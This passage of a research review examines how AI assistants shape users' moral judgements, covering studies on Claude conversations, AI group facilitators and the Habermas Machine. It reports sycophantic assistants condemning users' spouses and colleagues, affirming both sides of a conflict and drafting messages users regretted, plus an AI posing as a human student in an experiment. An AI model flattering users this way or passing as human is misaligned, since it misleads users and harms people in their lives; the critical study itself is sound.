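Sharma and colleagues found that in the moderate and severe cases, the assistant most often judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life. It also often told users what to do, or declared an action right or wrong. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely pushed back.

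A language model sorted the cases into groups and summarised each one. In a group about marriages, users asked whether they were crazy or whether their spouse was a narcissist, and the assistant called the spouse's behaviour manipulation or abuse. Some users reported confronting their spouse, sending messages the assistant had drafted, or planning to separate. In a group about affairs, the assistant described betrayed spouses as "emotionally dead" and told users what they deserved. In a group about work, the assistant called colleagues "toxic" or "cowards", and some users resigned or cut off contact. The phrases in the summaries are illustrations, not exact quotations, and do not show how often the assistant used such words.

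The assistant's values may not have determined the verdict, even though these users seem to be deferring to it. Suppose the laptop seller writes that their uncle is a bully who expects everything from the family at a discount, and asks whether the uncle is manipulative. The assistant says yes, and the seller stops speaking to him. If the uncle had written first, about a relative who breaks promises for money, the assistant might have condemned the seller instead. This is plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that models often affirm both sides of a conflict.

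A high rating on the scale could therefore mean either that the assistant overrode the user's values or that it repeated them with more authority. The affair cases look more like repetition. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained Claude to favour affairs, and a betrayed spouse who asked about the same marriage would probably have received sympathy too.

Even when the user chooses the direction, the assistant may make the judgment more severe. A user might begin by thinking that their husband is selfish and end by thinking that he is a narcissist who can't change. The assistant has then turned a complaint into a diagnosis, and people are more likely to leave someone over a diagnosis than over a complaint.

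### Why finding no distorted judgement settles little

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had led to actual distortion. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Many of the users who acted against their values had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no cases in which the assistant had distorted a user's value judgement.

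Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations is strong evidence that the cases this method can detect are rare. A common rule of thumb puts their highest plausible rate at three divided by the sample size, or about two in a million here. The method probably misses most cases, so the overall rate could be higher.

The method depends on users realising, within the same conversation, that something went wrong. Someone who regrets sending a message often has an angry reply as evidence of the mistake, but a person whose values have changed will judge the result by their new values and may see nothing to regret. A seller who has come to believe that family promises don't count wouldn't complain that the assistant had misled them. If they changed their mind again a year later, they would be unlikely to go back to the old conversation to say so. If the change took place gradually over 50 conversations,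 it wouldn't be visible in any single one.

Nobody has shown that the classifier would recognise such a case either. For false beliefs and regretted actions, the researchers refined their instructions to the model using a few real examples. They looked for examples of distorted value judgements in conversations that users had rated, but found none. Yet they also report an approval rate for rated conversations with distorted value judgements, which suggests that the classifier flagged some there. The paper's finding of no cases is therefore weak evidence that assistants don't distort users' values, though it isn't evidence that they do.

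The main ratings are better tested, but only against one person's labels for 50 conversations. That person used seven scales, three for kinds of distortion potential and four for conditions, such as vulnerability, that might make distortion more likely. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of agreement, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

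Small errors also matter when the thing being measured is rare. If Opus had wrongly rated as severe one in 150 of the conversations that passed the first screen, those mistakes alone would amount to about 0.05% of the whole sample, which is within the range the paper gives for severe value judgement distortion potential. Other errors would lower the measured rates. When the team tested the screen, it wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Claude was also rating Claude's conversations, and might overlook habits that it shares. Sharma and colleagues advise against reading the rates as precise estimates.

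### Users' approval and the rise over time

The researchers studied approval and changes over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe value judgement distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those with the other kinds of potential. So the users who gave ratings tended to approve of conversations in which they handed over moral judgement.

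This result fits the preference for agreeable assistants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but flattery isn't the only explanation. Someone who has worried about a decision for weeks may be grateful for a clear answer, and the answer may be good. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated an assistant that turned the question back to them. Sharma and colleagues suggest the result could reflect a lasting desire to defer.

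To find out whether training on people's preferences encourages this behaviour, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's thinking, and generated 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant took over. The developers had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so one trained only on users' ratings might do worse.

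The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase continued over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics probably doesn't either, because the share also rose within the topics where such conversations were most common.

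The people who leave ratings may have changed instead. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 20 of them users hand over their judgement, and another 300 are complaints about faulty answers. If a better model removes the reasons for those complaints, the same 20 conversations make up 2.9% of the total instead of 2%, although users defer no more than before. The paper raises this possibility and also suggests that users may have grown more comfortable disclosing their problems.

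### How often Claude sided with its users

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, measured how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. It sampled 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the responses in the sample and also classified the responses.

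| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations | Share of those in which the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Many of the values had little to do with morality. Users most often stated authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and authenticity came up most in marketing, fiction and career advice. Helping someone write a clear cover letter doesn't settle a moral question, so the high rate of support doesn't show that users usually get their way on moral questions.

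Claude was more likely to reframe users' values in conversations about mental health and relationships, where it acknowledged their concern and then offered another way to see it. It was also especially likely to appeal to "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" when users asked for relationship advice, which may reflect its own leaning. The son who is worried about his mother might ask what he owes her and get an answer about boundaries. Claude's strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. In those cases Claude usually followed its own values in what it wrote, but the records don't show whether this changed what users thought.

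Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20% of the conversations in which Claude supported a user who had stated a value, compared with about 1% of those in which it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is a suitable response to the user or sycophancy. The method didn't record who raised a value first, so the user could also have been mirroring Claude. A conversation in which the user took up honesty after Claude mentioned it in its first reply would look the same as one in which Claude echoed the user.

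To protect privacy, the study counted a user's values only if the user stated them outright, but it counted Claude's even when Claude only implied them. It found values on Claude's side in nearly every conversation and on the user's side in fewer than half. Because the standards differed, this gap is weak evidence of who contributed more.

### Who supplies the moral language

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, used the same method on both parties and compared people talking to ChatGPT with people talking to each other. They took 15,881 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Qiu and colleagues also used. The 10,784 conversations between people came from Topical-Chat, in which pairs chat about topics after receiving background reading.

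A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 on each of five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a message that began "You have to give respect to get respect" scored 0.97 on authority. A message's moral intensity is the sum of its five scores, from 0 to 5.

ChatGPT scored higher than its users on all five themes. The largest average gaps were 0.052 for loyalty and 0.046 for authority, while no gap between two people was larger than 0.005. ChatGPT's moral intensity also stayed at about 0.40 throughout, whereas in conversations between people, moral intensity rose gradually through the middle. Mitiaeva and Xiao take this as a sign that the AI's morality is set in advance and doesn't respond to the user.

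The five gaps are small, totaling only 0.20 out of a possible 5. They may also reflect message length, since longer messages have more room for moral language. ChatGPT's messages averaged 1,008 words after cleaning, compared with 516 for its users and about 60 for the people in Topical-Chat. The researchers controlled for length when analyzing what makes one message resemble the next, but that doesn't show that the gaps in moral language would remain under the same control.

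The tasks differed too. If a user asks in one line for a story about a loyal soldier, ChatGPT may write a page about loyalty. The classifier would attribute the moral content to ChatGPT, although the user chose the theme. The people in Topical-Chat were talking as equals, so neither had any reason to write a story for the other.

The models were also old, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each accounting for about 35% of the ChatGPT conversations. Moral intensity was highest for GPT-3.5 and lowest for GPT-4.1 Mini, the newest model, so current assistants may use less moral language than these averages suggest.

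Even a fair comparison of moral language wouldn't show whose values prevailed, because the classifier scores how strongly a message expresses a theme. It doesn't assess the reasoning or record which conclusion the message supports. If one seller wanted to keep the promise and another wanted the $300, an assistant could agree with both, praising family loyalty to the first and fairness to the second, with the same moral intensity each time.

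The study's measure of how much the two parties adapt to each other has a similar limitation. It compares neighbouring messages on vocabulary, grammatical words, polite phrases and emotional tone. ChatGPT's use of language about purity was associated with greater similarity in the next exchange, which Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret as users moving towards its moral outlook. But a user who replied "there is nothing impure about it" would repeat ChatGPT's vocabulary while rejecting its view.

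### Who asks assistants for moral guidance

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 348 people in the US in March 2025 and another 347 that September. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though religious institutions have warned against relying on AI for moral guidance. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, which account for about a tenth of the differences between people. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

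The main explanation seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. The surveys covered 13 other sources of advice, none of them religious, and people who prayed and attended services more often also consulted these sources more often. This habit accounted for most of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots for moral advice, while seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. Once the researchers allowed for these two factors, general respect for authority made no significant difference.

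These two explanations have different implications for dominance. A believer who also asks a sister and an old friend is less likely to end up with the assistant's view, just as a second adviser limits the first one's influence in the averaging model. There is less protection for a believer who regards the assistant as an authority. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority had higher rates of distortion potential and more signs of actual distortion.

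Zheng and colleagues' surveys show which people ask more often, but not what they do with the answers. The surveys also rely on correlations, so something else, such as a difficult year, could cause people both to pray and to seek advice. Believers who join online survey panels may be more comfortable with chatbots than other believers.

AI advice to believers may not reflect their faith. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), three studies by a group of universities found that AI systems sideline religious perspectives when users most need them. The systems also steered people who asked about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. A Christian who asks whether to forgive her brother might hear about protecting her well-being and nothing about what her church teaches. She could mention her faith and ask again, but someone unsure of their beliefs might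 not notice what was missing.

### Whose values prevail in which conversations

In these records, different parties seem to dominate in different settings. When a user describes a quarrel, they probably affect the verdict more than the assistant does, because the assistant hears only their side and seldom pushes back. When a user asks for something harmful, the assistant's values usually determine what it writes. The assistant's leaning probably matters most to people without a firm view, such as someone considering a new religion. These are inferences, because each transcript contains only one starting view for each party, so we can't see whether a different one would have changed the conclusion.

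A company could come closer to a proper test without having staff read private messages. A language model could rewrite users' opening messages about quarrels from the other person's point of view, keeping the facts the same, and the company could give both versions to its assistant. If the assistant sided with the writer of each version, the user's starting view would be determining its verdict, but if it sided with the same person both times, it would be applying its own standard. Giving the same messages to a second assistant with different leanings would show how much the verdict depends on the assistant.

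This would still only show what assistants tell people. To learn whether people accept it, the company would have to ask volunteers for their view of the quarrel before the conversation and again some weeks later.

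## Trials of other arrangements: assistants that question, join a group or mediate

Researchers have tried assistants that ask questions, take part in a group discussion, or draft a statement that a divided group can accept. Even if such an assistant gives no verdict, it still has to choose what to ask, repeat or leave out, so the user's values may not be the only ones that affect the conclusion.

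### Assistants that ask without advising

The philosophical argument for a Socratic assistant is that users do the moral reasoning themselves by answering its questions. Recent versions mostly help people with personal decisions rather than moral dilemmas. The assistant in *Why This and Not That?* (2026) told participants who wanted its opinion that it couldn't give one. An experiment in *Thinking Assistants* (2023) measured how deeply people reflected with a blank text box, with assistants that asked questions, and with assistants that asked questions and gave information. People can reflect deeply without changing their minds or getting better at explaining a decision, and it still seems unclear whether assistants that ask questions help with either on moral questions.

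The instructions for one assistant in *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) show how hard it is to write a neutral question. The assistant asks one short question at a time to help the user explore things they may have overlooked, but it must not lead them or introduce a new viewpoint. These aims conflict when the user has overlooked a moral consideration. Suppose the son who is thinking about a care home hasn't mentioned his mother's neighbours. "How would the move affect her friendships?" might be the most useful question, but it introduces a consideration. The assistant could stay within its instructions by asking "Is there anything about her life you haven't mentioned?", but he could easily say no.

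A group experiment comes closer to showing whether questions steer people. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had groups of three strangers divide real donations among charities, a choice that depends on values and has no agreed answer. In each of three rounds, members divided a budget among three charities alone, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, and then divided it alone again. In the second of the paper's two studies, 225 groups each had one round without an AI, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem. The problem it detected most often was agreement without reasons, and many participants praised its questions for making them think harder.

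Neither AI brought the groups significantly closer to agreement, but both changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than with no AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. An equal split would give each charity a third, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share. This analysis was exploratory and involved 18 comparisons (nine charities for each of two AI facilitators), which raises the risk of a false positive, though the reported significance (p < 0.001) would survive a correction for that.

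It is less clear whose values caused the shift. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AIs often repeated the splits people proposed, which made unusual proposals look more respectable. If the people with unusual proposals mostly wanted to give that charity very little, the AI may have amplified their values without adding any of its own. Alternatively, its questions may have made it easier to argue for the other charities. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving different groups different questions about the same three charities.

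Participants generally preferred having an AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But people took slightly fewer turns with either AI (14 per round, against 15 without one), and the turns were no more evenly shared. They used words such as "because" and "think" at similar rates whichever instructions the AI had. So people can feel that questions deepened a discussion even when simple measures of it hardly change, although word counts would not show whether the reasons themselves improved.

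### A hidden AI member in a discussion group

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, 217 university students discussed whether a driverless car should swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. In 31 groups, three students talked to one another. In the other 62, two students talked to a third member who was secretly an AI built on GPT-5. In 29 of these groups, the AI was supportive, meaning it was warm and looked for consensus. In the other 33, it was contrarian, meaning it questioned claims and raised alternatives.

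The students chose an option alone, spent ten minutes trying to agree on a ranking, and then chose alone again. To pass as a person, the AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and replied only half the time. It could take no more than three turns in a row. Students correctly identified the AI about a quarter of the time.

| Third member | Reasoning score | Share of words about care | Drift between moral themes | Estimated chance of changing one's choice |
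|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive AI | 0.86 | 7.25% | 4.16 | 21% |
| Contrarian AI | 0.77 | 8.25% | 4.72 | 30% |
| Another student | 0.76 | 7.84% | 6.48 | 17% |

The reasoning score is the share of a person's claims that two human coders judged to come with a reason, a condition or both. For example, "we should save the pedestrians because there are ten of them" counts towards the score, but the same claim without the reason doesn't. Students with a supportive AI scored about 0.10 higher than students in all-human groups, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.18. The contrarian AI made no detectable difference.

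The score measures the form of a claim, not where it came from. If the AI, under the name Kevin, writes that the car should protect the passenger because people won't buy a car that might sacrifice them, a student who repeats this a minute later gets the same credit as one who thought of it unaided. Students may also have copied the supportive AI's style, adding "because" and "unless" to views they already held. To find out whether the students reasoned more independently, the researchers would have to trace who first gave each reason or test whether students could apply it to a new dilemma without the AI. Replacing a student with an AI also left fewer people in the conversation, which may have given each of them more room to explain.

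The shift in moral vocabulary was small too. According to the paper, the contrarian AI modestly broadened the moral framing of the discussion, particularly through appeals to care. Students in contrarian groups used about four more care words per thousand words than those in all-human groups. But the statistically significant result concerns care words relative to authority words, and most of it seems to come from a drop of about a quarter in talk about authority. That looks more like a change of emphasis than a wider range of values. Groups with either AI also moved less between moral themes, which could mean they were more focused or that they settled too early.

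About a fifth of the students changed their choice, and their original choice best predicted whether they did. The differences between the three kinds of group weren't significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of the contrarian AI. A test for dominance would have to vary the AI's starting view, with one AI arguing for swerving and another for staying on course. The researchers told the AI how to behave but gave it no verdict to defend, so the results can at most suggest that the students' values dominated.

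Groups can also have mixes other than one AI among three members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment on how groups form shared conventions, which isn't a moral task. The outcome depended on the proportion of AI members, but their influence didn't simply grow as more were added. When there were few, they sped up agreement while adapting to the language people were already using.

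An AI member can also represent people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a trial in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, where a tool used the discussion to simulate what absent stakeholders might contribute. Participants and facilitators said it raised points they hadn't considered, but that its answers could be too general, and they worried about relying on it. The son could use such a tool to simulate what an 82-year-old might say about leaving home. Its answers might mention neighbours but wouldn't include his mother's card games, which he can ask her about directly.

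### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A mediator has to turn several people's views into one text. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants considered mostly public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and a typical group had five members.

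1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winning draft. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. The members rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
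6. The members privately criticise the winner. The machine uses their criticisms to draft revised statements, which they rank in turn.
7. Each member says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

Members never talk to each other. The machine also does most of the voting for them, since each round produces 64 drafts and people see only four. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

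### Results, and how minorities fared

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human mediator, who was a participant given some training and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over mediators who weren't professionals. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, and a further experiment showed that this was partly because the machine had used their criticisms.

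Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one has a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, the gap didn't change.

Minority opinions had more weight in the revised statements than the minority's share of the group. On average, 29% of a group's members held the minority view. The researchers converted the opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to estimate how much each side's opinions contributed to each statement. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. However, opinion shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority (in 29% to 32% of discussions, compared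 with 20% to 26%).

A statement can also give a minority view plenty of space without giving it much influence. Suppose four members of a group think grown-up children should have to help pay for a parent's care, and one doesn't. The statement "Children should contribute, although some of us worry about families who can't afford it" includes the dissenter's concern but still recommends what the majority wanted. The weight of 0.36 can't show whether the dissenter got more than a mention of that concern. Outside judges saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view.

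Participants adopted the machine's wording more often than they reported changing their minds. In about 67% of discussions, members said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, but they reported moving closer to the group in only 30%. The machine may have written what they had meant all along, or they may have accepted its account of their view without noticing small changes.

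Tessler and colleagues replicated the main results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. This time every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a similar direction across groups on about five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant relationship between how far the machine's statements leaned to one side and how far groups moved.

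That check is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out influence from the machine. It measured only how far statements leaned for or against a proposal, so it could miss other slants, such as stressing compassion over cost. The assembly also had no comparison group that considered the nine questions without the machine. A better check would give the same written opinions to two mediators, one leaning towards open borders and one leaning against them, and compare the groups' final views.

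The charity experiment's live facilitators were a later test of AI mediation, but not a replication of the Habermas Machine study. They were ordinary models given instructions, whereas the Habermas Machine's models had extra training for the task. Groups in the charity experiment also agreed so much without help (a median of 91 on a 100-point scale after the first discussion) that a mediator had little room to increase agreement.

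### Where a mediator's values can enter

Each step of the procedure could favour some people over others. Members can vote only for statements that have been drafted, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the machine prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts cover the range of members' views. The predicted rankings could also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, who would then lose influence even though the election looks equal. People over 65 were underrepresented among the participants whose ratings trained the machine, which could matter in a discussion of care homes.

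The voting rule has values built into it as well. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the machine's rule, the Schulze method, favours majorities. Suppose five people choose between three statements about paying for a parent's care:

| Statement | Three members rank it | Two members rank it |
|---|---|---|
| A: children must pay a share | 1st | 3rd |
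| B: children who can afford it should be asked to help | 2nd | 2nd |
| C: children should never have to pay | 3rd | 1st |

A wins under the Schulze method, since three of the five people prefer it to each of the others. But the other two like it least, so it is hardly common ground. Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group of members a veto in proportion to its size. Members who make up a share *s* of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − *s* of the alternatives to it. The two dissenters make up 40%, so they can block A if they prefer more than 60% of the statements to it, and they prefer two of the three, or 67%. The other three members can block C in the same way, which leaves B as the only statement nobody can block.

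This rule would guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion, whereas Tessler and colleagues showed only that they had it on average. In tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. Outside values can still affect the outcome under the veto, because a group's power to block a draft depends on which drafts count as the alternatives, and this gives whoever controls the drafting model some control over the result. If the model produced ten slightly different versions of A, dissenters would find it much harder to block any one of them.

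The instructions given to a mediating model can also slant what it writes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* includes an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one component of the prompt X gave the model. Readers who used the feature had no obvious way of knowing this.

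### Whether agreement is the right target

Some critics object more to the Habermas Machine's aim than to its execution. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A post on BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The machine keeps participants apart, which leaves out most of that side, although privacy may help people say what they think. For example, a family might accept a well-drafted statement about the mother's future and still need to talk through the disagreement they had avoided.

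Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement without sharing everything in it. That's a reasonable defence, but high ratings alone can't show whether members understood one another's reasons. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, recommends a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, the Deliberative Reason Index. Each member rates a list of considerations, such as the importance of living near friends, and ranks some policies. For each pair of members, one correlation shows how similar their ratings are and another shows how similar their rankings are. Then:

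index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the index is 0.6. If both correlations are −0.5, the two people disagree about most things, but the index is 1 because they disagree about policy about as much as one would expect from their reasons. A rise in the index after discussion therefore suggests that people have connected their conclusions to their reasons more consistently, whether or not they agree.

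Flechtner applied the index to groups made up entirely of AI models, in 1,980 discussions of 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. The discussions were as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose only slightly, and more on tractable questions than on ethically contested ones. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. This result is weak evidence about the Habermas Machine, which gets its opinions from people. Measuring the index before and after people used the machine would test it more directly.

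### What developers tell their models to do

Most people ask an assistant moral questions alone, and the developer's written rules shape how it should respond. Anthropic's 2026 constitution asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues by default, and to give balanced information where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Claude may decline to share its view even when asked. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asks its models to set out the relevant context on moral questions, such as laws and differing cultural views, generally without taking a stance. It makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, which the models should plainly call wrong.

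The two companies' rules are similar on public controversies such as abortion, and both aim to leave users to reach their own conclusions. The rules give less guidance about the laptop, which is a moral question but hardly a public controversy. If the seller asks whether it would be wrong to break the promise, Claude could give a frank opinion without breaking the rule about volunteering opinions. A model following OpenAI's text might describe the considerations on each side, but it would still have to choose which to put first.

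A rule about balance therefore limits the opinions an assistant states more than it limits which facts the assistant chooses to mention. Neither of the two accurate replies about the mother's falls and her friendships states an opinion.

Evidence on whether models comply with their developers' guidance is mostly indirect. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes passed judgement on users' spouses and co-workers, but the conversations they studied were from December 2025, before Anthropic published the 2026 text. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4 moved its moral ratings towards the user's, which appears to conflict with OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, though the models could answer only with a number. A direct test would have users on both sides of a contested question ask about it in their own words. Raters who didn't know each user's side could then check whether the assistant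 volunteered a view and whether it gave users on each side the strongest case against their position.

### Simpler safeguards

Users could also protect themselves with a few habits, which might work better than warnings did with biased writing assistants. One is to write down their own view before asking. Participants did this in the car experiment, the charity experiment, the trials of the Habermas Machine, and the experiments with steered assistants by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues. Many still shifted their views, so writing one down first doesn't make people immune. It may reduce the influence, but these experiments can't show by how much because every participant recorded a view first.

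Krügel and colleagues found that people are poor at telling afterwards whether advice changed their judgement. A written answer can also help with this, because someone who wrote "I'd probably take the $300" before getting advice can at least see that they changed their mind and ask themselves why.

A second habit is to consult advisers who disagree. The groups who read one another's opinions without a mediator ended up no less divided, which suggests that seeing several views doesn't by itself pull people towards one of them. That would ease worries about dominance, but division was measured for whole groups, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

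AI advisers may not disagree enough for this to help. Flechtner's groups of models began with fairly similar views, and instructing them to play different people didn't make their discussions develop as human ones do. A user who consults a panel of AI advisers should check that they reach different conclusions on the question at hand. Instructing an adviser to disagree may not help either, since the contrarian member in the car experiment didn't noticeably improve the students' reasoning.

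The third habit is to delay the assistant's recommendation so that the user thinks about the question before hearing an answer. The questioning AI in the charity experiment used a related approach, but it delayed the group's conclusion instead, by interrupting when members had agreed without giving reasons. It interrupted several times in a typical five-minute discussion, which some participants found annoying.

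An experiment on the laptop dilemma could test both delaying the recommendation and having sellers write down their own view first. Researchers would randomly assign sellers to an assistant that argued for keeping the promise or one that argued for the sale. They would also randomize whether sellers wrote down a view first and whether the recommendation came at once or after ten minutes of questions. If a safeguard worked, the two groups' conclusions would be closer together with it than without it. The researchers would also need some dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, because a safeguard that made people ignore bad advice might make them ignore good advice too.
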